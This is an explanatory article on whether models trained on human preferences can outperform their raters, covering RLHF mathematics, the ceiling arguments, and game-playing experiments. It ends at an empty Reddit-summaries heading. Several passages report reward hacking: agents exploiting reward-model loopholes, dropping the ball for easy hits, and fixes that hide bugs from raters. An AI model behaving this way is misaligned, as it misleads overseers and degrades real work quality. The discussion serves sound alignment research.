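# Can models trained on human preferences become more competent than their raters?

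## What does it mean for a model to exceed its raters?

Preference training shapes an AI model using people's judgements of which outputs are better. These people are called raters, or labelers in many papers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and which Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used for their own language models. Since the raters' opinions are the training signal, one might expect the model to become only about as competent as the raters. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "more competent than the raters" means, and people who argue about this do not always mean the same thing.

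### How the training works

A language model starts with pretraining, which *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens to autocomplete. The model reads a text one word at a time and guesses the next word. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model slightly so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. The text comes mostly from the web, and raters play no part at this stage. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning, a round of training on written questions and answers, mostly fixes this.

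Then the raters come in. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The later stages need far more scores than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the picks:

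P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Say the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The formula predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The loss on a pair, which training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training then lowers A's score relative to B's. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

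The score predicts which answer a rater will choose, and the formula doesn't account for whether A is correct. As Lambert points out, the model can learn from a comparison even if every answer in it is wrong.

In the reinforcement learning stage the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raters do not read these answers. Because the reward model only approximates their opinions, and does so best for outputs like the ones they compared, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

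training reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to that answer, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. The average of ln(p_new/p_start) over the answers of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions.

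*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β × ln(p_new / p_start), so the loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The raters' choices still determine which answer in each pair the training favors.

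*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern that later systems built on. OpenAI started from GPT-3, its large language model at the time, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs for training the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so even a model that perfectly copied one contractor would often have disagreed with another.

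The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. But both results compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, not with what the contractors could have written themselves.

### Doing the task and judging it

The contractors for InstructGPT both wrote answers and ranked them. Writing drew on their performing skill, meaning how well someone does the task themselves, and ranking drew on their judging skill, meaning how reliably someone tells better outputs from worse ones. A model trained to copy written answers will tend to pick up the writer's limits too, whereas ranking doesn't require the rater to produce an answer.

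Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can "recognize" the desired behaviour without necessarily being able to demonstrate it. One of their examples was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate one, a person would probably have to work out the forces on each joint at every instant, and it is not clear how to write a scoring rule for one either. But people can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and say which looks more like a backflip. The researchers made 900 such comparisons in under an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

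In the Atari game Q\*bert, however, the same method with human raters produced an agent that never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, the agent was limited by the raters' ability to judge the clips, regardless of how well they could play.

Whether a model can exceed its raters is mainly a question of whether it can do the task better than they would. A model could do this without being a better judge of the task than they are.

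### Better than which rater?

Raters differ, so we have to specify which of them the model should beat. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four grades of "superhuman". All four are defined for questions with true numerical answers, and error is the average squared distance from those answers. An invented example with three raters and four questions shows how a model can meet some grades but not others.

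| Question (true answer) | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average of the three answers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20) | 24 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 (40) | 38 | 46 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 3 (60) | 60 | 64 | 56 | 60 | 62 |
| 4 (80) | 82 | 80 | 72 | 78 | 78 |
| **Mean squared error** | 6 | 17 | 21 | 2 | 4 |

To reach a grade, the model's error has to be no larger than the error in the third column below.

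| Grade | What the model has to match | Error to match | Model (error 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person: the mean of the raters' separate errors | 14.7 | Passes |
| Medium | The averaged answer: the error of the raters' mean answer | 2 | Fails |
| Strong | The best person: the smallest error of any one rater | 6 | Passes |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question: the error left if whoever is closest answers each time | 1 | Fails |

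The model is better than every one of its raters but worse than the average of their answers, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in the average. "Medium" and "strong" are slightly unfortunate names because, as Cunningham notes, neither grade implies the other. If B and C were replaced with two people who overestimate every answer by 6, the averaged answer's error would rise to about 19 while A's stayed at 6. A model with an error of 10 would then beat the averaged answer and lose to A. Even the super-strong grade does not guarantee a win over the averaged answer. If two raters always miss by 4 in opposite directions, their average is always exactly right, and no model can beat it.

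Cunningham thinks a model trained only to imitate people can easily reach the first three grades by cancelling noise and combining different people's expertise. He thinks beating the best person on every question would take something more, and he regards that last grade as the interesting one. But the best-person grade is already enough to refute the claim that no model can outdo the people who trained it.

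Real cases can be as hard to classify as the invented one. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts chess, where the best programs are rated near 3700 and the best human 2837, with CheXNet, a 2017 system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. CheXNet did better than three of the four radiologists in its study, so one could fairly call it better than most radiologists, but it fell short of the best one on that panel.

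A high average across questions can also hide severe failures. Scientific American reported on adversarial programs that play Go rather weakly but had learned to exploit blind spots in top Go systems, and people can use the same tactics to win. David Wu, who developed one of those systems, KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". All four of Cunningham's grades describe average performance.

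### What counts as evidence

The best evidence comes from a measure of success that does not depend on the training raters' opinions. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons, hid the true score of each game or simulator from them, and then checked how well they had scored. If the raters had been systematically wrong about what good play looks like, the agents' scores would have revealed this. With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to agents trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons outscored one that the same learning algorithm had trained on the game's own points, because the raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. However, these results compare agents only with other agents. A full test of whether they exceeded their raters would also need the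 scores of the contractors playing the games and doing the tasks themselves.

Many benchmarks look like independent tests but treat people's labels as the truth. Cunningham points out that such a benchmark cannot show that a model has surpassed the people who labelled it. If they see a dog in a photo where there is none, a model that correctly finds no dog loses a point. Cunningham suggests taking new photos of actual dogs, so that the correct answer depends on what was photographed rather than on people's labels. Some tasks have no such independent answer. For example, people can't check a sentence's meaning this way, because it is more or less what people take it to be.

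When a task has no objective measure of performance, the next best evidence is the judgement of experts who know more about the task than the raters did and who supplied none of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. That rules out the possibility that the model was tuned only to the quirks of the original 40 labelers. But the new labelers came from the same vendors and had not taken the screening test that the first group passed, so they could easily have shared the first group's blind spots.

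The training raters' own preference is the weakest evidence, and it was InstructGPT's main metric. It shows that training gave the raters more of what they chose. It also shows improvement if they reliably choose the better answer, but the metric can't be used to test whether they do. Ouyang and colleagues also used other measures, with mixed results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But the first version of the training lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some pretraining text back in repaired much of the damage and hardly changed the raters' preference for the model. The raters were judging answers to customers' prompts, not reading tests, so we can't say that they overlooked a mistake, but anyone who watched only their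 ratings would have missed the loss.

### Which stage of training made the difference

Even if a model outperforms its raters on an independent measure, preference training may not be the cause. Bowman gives two reasons why language models can outperform people. They pretrain on far more text than any person reads, and reinforcement learning can teach them helpful behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. A model that knows more medicine than its raters may have learned it during pretraining.

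Current training recipes also build skill through verifiable rewards, which are training signals from automatic checks such as unit tests or comparisons with known answers. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. He says the preference stage mainly made the model better at conversation, with some gains in other skills, and the last stage was meant to improve core skills such as mathematics. Later reasoning models rely much more on verifiable rewards. If one of them calculates better than its raters, the raters' opinions are not the obvious explanation.

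Researchers disagree about how much the stages after pretraining can add to a model's abilities. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, these stages bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has. The gains can still be large, as when the Allen Institute raised one small model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing only the later stages. Lambert now expects the view to hold only for lighter training, because developers of frontier models spend more and more computation on reinforcement learning. Under either view, a model can exceed its raters at a skill without having learned it from them. The raters may only have selected the skill from those the model already had.

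A model's raters can be hard to identify. In many open datasets, another language model makes the comparisons, and according to Lambert, the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is unknown.

Older experiments are easier to interpret because the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained began from random settings and had not been trained on any text. The researchers also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because a robot can learn from it that falling over is bad. The agents could therefore learn what they should do only from the raters' comparisons. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to compare the same model before and after the preference stage. Ouyang and colleagues also did this, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version that had only imitated the contractors' written answers. Training on comparisons clearly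 added something that the demonstrations had not, although the measure was again the raters' own preference.

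## Why would raters' competence set a limit?

Preference training makes a model produce more of what raters score highly. If raters can't tell that one answer is better than another, nothing in the training favours the better one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) put this more strongly than most, writing that relying on human judgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. David Silver had a central part in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

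### Who argues for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton are talking about prejudgement, their term for an expert deciding whether an action is good before anyone has seen what it leads to. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, Silver and Sutton count that report as a "grounded" reward, meaning one that comes from the environment, like an exam result or a resting heart rate. They accept people as a source of reward as long as people report consequences instead of guessing at them.

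In AlphaGo's second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators felt sure that move 37 was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's win. Kahn (2026) points out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that raters might well have given such a move a thumbs-down. AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, so nobody's opinion of the move mattered. The same experts could easily see who had won at the end of the game, which fits the distinction between prejudging an action and observing its result.

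Silver and Sutton also imagine an agent trained on expert answers from an earlier era. Three hundred years ago it might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and a thousand years ago in theistic terms. Training on ratings would have limited it in the same way, because every rater in 1725 would have marked down a correct answer that used relativity, and hiring more raters would not have helped.

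Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, fears that a model could already carry out the better strategy but won't, whereas Silver and Sutton fear that it will never discover it. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes the problem as answering a yes-or-no question without access to the truth, such as whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Developers can still pay people to answer most such questions. Once tasks get too hard for that, Leike expects strong models to be "severely under elicited", with abilities that training fails to bring out. His evidence comes from experiments in which small models labelled data for large ones, and he calls this reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he describes people as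 still able to read and understand what models produce, and treats supervising work they can't understand as an open problem.

The same concern appears in much of the alignment literature. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wrote that training on human demonstrations or judgements fails if a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, think RLHF works very well as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If an assistant wrote a million lines of very complicated code, to use their example, raters couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, or even whether it was safe to run.

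One of Bowman's eight claims is that human performance on a task isn't an upper bound on a language model's performance. He adds that people have already taught models to do some simple tasks more accurately than the people themselves. This conflicts less than it seems to with the worry raised by Silver, Sutton, Leike and Burns. Bowman denies that models are limited by how well people perform a task, while the other four worry that models are limited by how well people can judge the results. If people can judge better work than they can produce, both sides could be right.

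### Copying people and learning from their judgements

A person's skill at a task matters most when a model learns from their demonstrations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research plan, through the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. Someone demonstrating good Go has to know which moves win games, whereas someone giving feedback only has to judge the outcome, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good ones. Leike and colleagues therefore expect that imitating people's behaviour will not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance.

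Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the people who write demonstrations get it right 60% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly is also right 60% of the time, and its training penalises any departure from that rate, even an improvement.

Now suppose raters compare the two answers, and this copying model is the starting point for reinforcement learning. If raters pick the right answer 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula makes its reward higher than the wrong answer's by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. With the usual penalty for drift, the model maximizes its training reward by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of a right answer rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 1.5 × exp(1.39/0.5), or 24, so the model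 is right 96% of the time.

| How often raters pick the right answer | How often the model gives it after training |
|---|---|
| 80% | 96% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% (no change) |
| 40% | 40% |

Training a model to copy people's answers preserves their mix of right and wrong ones, while training it on their judgements amplifies whichever answer they tend to favour. With a smaller penalty, the figures in the first two rows would approach 100% and the one in the last row would approach zero. Raters who are slightly better than chance on a question can therefore train a model that is nearly always right about it, but raters who usually prefer the wrong answer make the model worse.

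The limit on copying isn't absolute either. If the copying model always gave its most likely answer instead of varying its answers as people do, it would get this question right every time. This is one form of the noise-cancelling that Cunningham describes, and it doesn't work on questions that most demonstrators get wrong.

In an essay on inferring what people want from what they do, Paul Christiano, the backflip paper's lead author, argues more generally that a perfectly accurate model of a person "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system also needs some account of which behaviours are mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula is a crude account of this kind. It treats a rater's inconsistency as chance, but counts a mistake that raters make consistently as a real preference.

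### Five premises

It takes more than fallible raters to show that a model can't outdo them at the task itself. The full argument needs five premises:

1. The reward contains only what raters can perceive.
2. People judge a task no better than they perform it.
3. A group of raters knows no more than its members.
4. The model has no relevant knowledge beyond the ratings.
5. Nothing except raters can score outputs.

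If all scores come from raters, and raters score only what they perceive, training can favour only the qualities they perceive. If they also judge no better than they perform, and pooling their opinions adds nothing, training on their scores can't steer a model towards work better than the best rater's own. A model with no other source of knowledge has no other way to learn to do better. The argument depends on every one of these premises, so dropping any of them changes it.

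People can notice an effect without understanding its cause. Someone with a headache can report that the pain has stopped while knowing nothing about pharmacology, so a reward based on that report contains information about the drug that no rater has. The limit is therefore what raters can notice, not what they understand. They still miss slow or hidden effects. For example, two programs that behave identically in front of a rater get the same score, even if one has a security hole.

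If people can recognise better work than they can produce, the limit is the best work they can recognise. The DeepMind plan depends on this being true of many tasks. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as working out the answer. They think judging becomes easier than performing again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

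If a group can know more than its members, the limit is the raters' pooled judgement, which may be much better than the best rater's. Pooling cancels random errors, which differ between people and occasions, but it keeps shared errors, which most raters make in the same direction. It can also combine different people's knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers narrow specialists who can't answer a question that crosses several fields but can say that a particular option is wrong. For example, if a patient has four possible diagnoses and three specialists each rule out the one in their own field, the remaining diagnosis is the right one, even though none of them could have picked it alone.

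If a model learned a skill in pretraining, the ratings only have to elicit it, as Burns and colleagues put it. They also note that the model may instead learn to imitate its supervisor's errors, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. So a model with skills from pretraining can exceed its raters, but there is no guarantee that it will. Silver and Sutton would add that people wrote the pretraining text too, and that it doesn't contain theorems or technologies nobody has thought of yet. That may limit what a model can learn from pretraining alone, but the limit is far above any one rater's knowledge.

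If something other than a rater can score the outputs, raters' competence no longer has to limit the model. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other substitutes for raters, including agreement among a model's own answers and observable changes in its environment. Creative writing and many open-ended questions can't be checked exactly, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Silver and Sutton recommend grounded rewards because raters' competence doesn't limit them, so success with these rewards is consistent with their argument.

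The people who warn of a ceiling don't rely on all five premises. Leike thinks evaluating is easier than producing, and Burns and colleagues expect models to know things their supervisors don't. The more defensible version of the argument omits the claim that people judge no better than they perform, and sets the ceiling at what raters can recognise. The question is then what happens when a model optimises for a judgement that is partly wrong.

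### True quality plus error

For any output x, the raters' judgement can be written as

J(x) = Q(x) + E(x)

where J is judged quality, Q is true quality and E is the error. Full optimisation finds the output with the highest J. That need not be the output with the highest Q. Suppose a rater has to score three ways of fixing a bug in a program, and that the rater's own fix would have a true quality of 5.

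| Output | True quality (Q) | Error (E) | Judged quality (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a conventional fix | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: an unusual fix that looks wrong | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| C: a neat fix that hides a second bug | 3 | +4 | 7 |

Training picks C, which is the worst of the three and worse than the rater's own work. If the rater learns to spot the hidden bug, C's judged quality falls to 3 and training picks A. The model now does better than the rater would have, but it still doesn't produce B. Training picks B only if the rater also recognises that the unusual fix is good.

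Silver and Sutton's ceiling concerns outputs like B, which raters undervalue. Outputs like C are a separate and worse danger because they can make a model less competent than its raters, not just limit its improvement.

The size of the loss depends on how the errors differ between outputs. Call the chosen output c and the best one b. Since c won, J(c) is at least as high as J(b), and rearranging gives

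Q(b) − Q(c) ≤ E(c) − E(b)

In the example, the loss is 9 − 3 = 6, and the errors differ by 8. Overrating everything by the same amount causes no loss. If no error is larger than 0.5 in either direction, the loss can't exceed 1, however hard the model optimises.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, one participant argues that approximations are safe if they are accurate everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in some places. The other objects that a measure can go wrong merely by being imperfect, and recalls drifting towards lighter books after setting a personal goal of pages read per day. The inequality supports the first view, because page count is a poor measure of reading for easy books in particular, and the goal led the participant to choose those books.

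The dialogue is about a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, a better reward model doesn't remove the errors, because the more accurately it predicts the ratings, the more accurately it reproduces E along with Q.

A reward model also adds errors of its own. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, imagines training AlphaGo on 100,000 human comparisons of board positions. He thinks people's impressions of a position could be misleading, but that it would be much worse that optimisation would soon find odd positions, unlike any the raters had compared, that the reward model happened to score very highly. This could happen even if every comparison were correct, so it has little to do with the raters' competence. More comparisons can reduce the reward model's own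 errors, but not the errors that the raters share.

Preference training can still work because raters correctly mark down the many plainly bad outputs, which the table leaves out. Getting rid of those outputs improves true quality. Problems start later, when the remaining differences in score are mostly error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which optimising an imperfect measure first helps with the real objective and, past some point, harms it.

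Error does not always lead to a ceiling, either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also write the reward as true quality plus error, and study what happens as the developer relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that true quality rises without limit if it has no upper bound, the errors are independent of it, and extreme values of both die off at least exponentially fast. If extreme errors are more common than that, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, because a few outputs with enormous errors account for the high reward. The scores of two open reward models they tested looked mostly like the safer case.

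However, they doubt that the errors are independent of quality in practice, and the ceiling argument holds only if the errors depend on quality. Raters seem most likely to undervalue the work that goes furthest beyond their understanding. Suppose they can distinguish levels of quality up to 7, and anything better also looks like a 7 to them. Their rating of an output of quality 8 then has an error of −1, and their rating of one of quality 9 has an error of −2. Training on these ratings doesn't favor either output over a 7, so any further improvement has to come from something other than the ratings.

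## Which tasks have trained models done better than the people who rated them?

The most direct way to test whether a model has outdone its raters is to have the raters do the task and compare the scores. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) did this with a video game. Later experiments with games and text mostly compared the model with other people, such as a game tester or the users of a website, which gives only indirect evidence about whether it outdid its raters.

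### Nine people and their bowling agents

The game was Atari Bowling, a version of ten-pin bowling with a maximum score of 270. The player moves a figure up or down to choose where to release the ball, bowls, and can then make the ball spin once on its way to the pins. Nine people each played two full games while the researchers recorded their scores. Each player then had ten minutes to practise training an agent. The researchers reset the agent, and each player spent 15 minutes watching it bowl and telling it when it was doing well or badly.

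These trainers gave positive or negative feedback on what the agent had just done, rather than choosing between two clips as raters do in most preference training. A neural network learned to predict this feedback from the screen and the agent's action, without training on the game's score. The agent always took the action with the best predicted feedback.

A trainer's signal arrives a little late and doesn't identify the action it refers to. Warnell and colleagues applied each signal equally to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so each signal covered about 76 steps, most of which probably had no effect on the result. But a session produced around a thousand signals, and with that many, the actions that tend to lead to good ratings can be distinguished from those that only happened shortly before them.

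The trainers tended to give feedback only after they saw how many pins had fallen, so the network had to learn which release point or spin had caused that result.

After 15 minutes, six of the nine agents bowled better than the people who had trained them, and the other three roughly matched theirs. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes, and by the end of the session it had also passed a professional game tester's average.

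The number of pins knocked down is a very good independent measure of skill, and the design rules out most other ways a model might surpass its raters. Each agent had a single trainer, so it couldn't benefit from pooling several people's opinions. It started with almost no knowledge, since its only earlier training was on compressing screen images from random play. Only the trainer scored its actions. The argument that models can't surpass their raters also depends on people judging a task no better than they perform it, which was not true in this game.

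The likely reason is that bowling well on an Atari takes precision. A person can see that a ball has knocked down all ten pins but may not be able to release the next one from the same spot and spin it at the same moment. A program that has found a good throw can repeat it much more easily.

The human scores are weaker evidence. The two recorded games were also meant to familiarise people with the game, so they may have been the first two that some trainers ever played. The trainers then spent 25 minutes training agents, and some might have caught up if they had spent that time practising the game themselves. The professional tester's score partly answers this objection, although it comes from one person.

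The researchers had also picked a game that suited their method. Other learning algorithms trained on the game's score for days and reached only 35 to 70 points, probably because the score changes too rarely to learn much from. The trainers gave feedback far more often, but frequent feedback wasn't enough by itself. When nine people used the same procedure with an older version of the method, which could learn only a linear relationship between the screen and the ratings, the agents learned nothing useful.

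*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey that shares an author with the bowling study, concludes from that study that the trainers' expertise doesn't cap the agent's performance. This is right if "expertise" means skill at bowling. The trainers still had to judge the throws, but counting fallen pins is very easy. The experiment doesn't show what happens on a task where people find it hard to tell a good result from a bad one.

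### Better trainers, better agents

A larger study examined whether it matters who trains the agent. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), which describes a research platform built at Duke University, had 50 people train agents on three games using an extended version of Deep TAMER. The agents played a simplified bowling game, searched a maze for treasure, and chased another character through a maze. Before training them, the participants took six short tests of abilities such as reflexes and mentally rotating shapes. The study reports no scores for the participants' own play, so it doesn't repeat the comparison between trainer and agent.

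The results do suggest that more able trainers produce better agents. Trainers' overall test scores correlated positively with their agents' scores in all three games, but the correlation was clearly significant only in the treasure hunt. In that game, the people who trained the best agents tended to be good at rotating and fitting shapes in their heads and at predicting where a moving ball would go. In the chase, quick reflexes mattered most.

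Zhang and colleagues are right not to draw a general conclusion from these correlations. They analysed five of the tests against three games, and one of those 15 pairs could easily look significant by chance.

The timing of feedback may also explain the reflex result. In the two maze games, the software applied each signal only to actions from the previous second or so, compared with the previous four seconds in bowling. Maze-game trainers who took longer than a second to react were rating the wrong moves, so they could teach badly even if they knew exactly what good play looked like.

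Human feedback also helped less in the hardest game. The 15 people with the best test scores trained bowling agents that beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 10 points out of a possible 100. Their agents learned faster than the ordinary ones in the treasure hunt but did no better in the chase. In the treasure hunt, a program that gave accurate, immediate feedback got better results than people did, but its agents also trained on the game's own reward, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

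These results are consistent with the bowling results if a rater's ability affects how good the agent gets but doesn't cap it at the rater's own level. A trainer who judges quickly and accurately gets a better agent than one who doesn't, and either might lose to the agent they trained.

Mixing human feedback with other rewards makes it harder to repeat the 2017 comparison cleanly. GUIDE, a later method from the same Duke group, lets a trainer give any rating between −1 and 1. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), it adds these ratings to a reward the game gives at the end. It then trains a model to predict the ratings and take over when the person leaves. If a GUIDE agent beat its trainer, the game's reward would be partly responsible.

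### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, since short clips don't make much sense to someone who has never played. Scores from those sessions could have been used to compare the agents with their raters, but the paper didn't report any.

Controlling a simulated robot is the kind of task on which judging and performing should differ most in difficulty. For the one-legged robot, the contractors had to pick the clip in which its middle moved further to the right, using height as a tiebreaker. Almost anyone can do this after reading two sentences of instructions. It's hard to imagine the contractors controlling the robot's joints by hand, but nobody had them try, so the claim that the agents outdid them is based on common sense rather than measurement.

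The robot experiments do give an idea of how much the raters' mistakes cost. The researchers also trained agents on comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. Depending on the robot, a human comparison was worth between half as much as one from the program and just as much. (For two of the eight robots, one of the researchers did the rating.)

Human raters did better than the program with the robot called Ant. Their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this hint was more useful than the small bonus for staying upright in the official score. Human ratings can therefore contain useful information that the official score lacks, although here it came from whoever wrote the instructions.

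On the Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons mostly did about as well as agents trained on the same number of comparisons from the program, or slightly worse. Only a follow-up study compares any of these agents with a person.

### Agents against a game tester

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games. The agents first learned to imitate the tester and then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, the "rater" was again a program that knew the true score. The third column of the table shows these agents' results. The last column shows the results of agents that used the same learning algorithm and recordings but trained on the game's score instead of comparisons.

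| Game | Tester's average | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
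| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents trained on comparisons beat the tester's average in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but Ibarz and colleagues count only Enduro and Pong as superhuman. Breakout scores varied a lot from run to run, depending on whether the agent learned to send the ball through a gap in the bricks and let it bounce around behind them. The tester's recordings don't contain this trick, so imitating them would not teach it.

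In the other six games the tester stayed ahead, often by a very wide margin. Rater incompetence can't explain this, because the program rated every clip by the true score. In five of the six, even the agent trained on the game's score did worse than the tester, so the learning algorithm wasn't good enough at those games, and better ratings would probably not have closed the gap.

Hero is the exception. The agent trained on the game's score comfortably beat the tester, but the agent trained on comparisons lost to the tester. The comparisons provided too little information. They covered less than 1% of the agent's play, and each one recorded only which clip was better, not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same rating against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100. Ratings can therefore hold an agent back even when they are all correct.

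When trained on 5,500 comparisons made by a program, the earlier agents of Christiano and colleagues would have beaten the same tester in only one of the six games that both studies used, Pong.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran some experiments with human contractors in place of the program. The agents did about as well as before in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could benefit from letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

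The strongest result with human raters comes from the game Enduro, where agents beat the tester in every version of the experiment, including those in which people made the comparisons. The game's score is a good measure of performance, but the tester wasn't a strong opponent. Ibarz and colleagues describe the tester's performance as relatively poor, and agents that had learned from recordings of the tester's play did worse than agents that hadn't.

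No one measured how well the contractors played. A contractor with no special experience would probably lose to a game tester at most games, so an agent that beats the tester is probably better than the contractors too. This inference is less safe for Pong, where the tester lost to the computer by eight points on average and an ordinary player might well do better.

Both Atari studies also found that raters had to keep rating as the agent improved. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on a finished reward model without adding comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes in the reward model, and their true scores collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising. With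 fresh comparisons, raters could mark down the use of each loophole soon after it appeared.

Bad tricks are easy to spot in Atari games because they look bad to anyone who knows the rules. The raters who supervised the agents that beat the tester could see when something had gone wrong, even if they couldn't have played as well themselves. Raters would find it harder to supervise a task where the tricks are less obvious.

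### Summaries of Reddit posts

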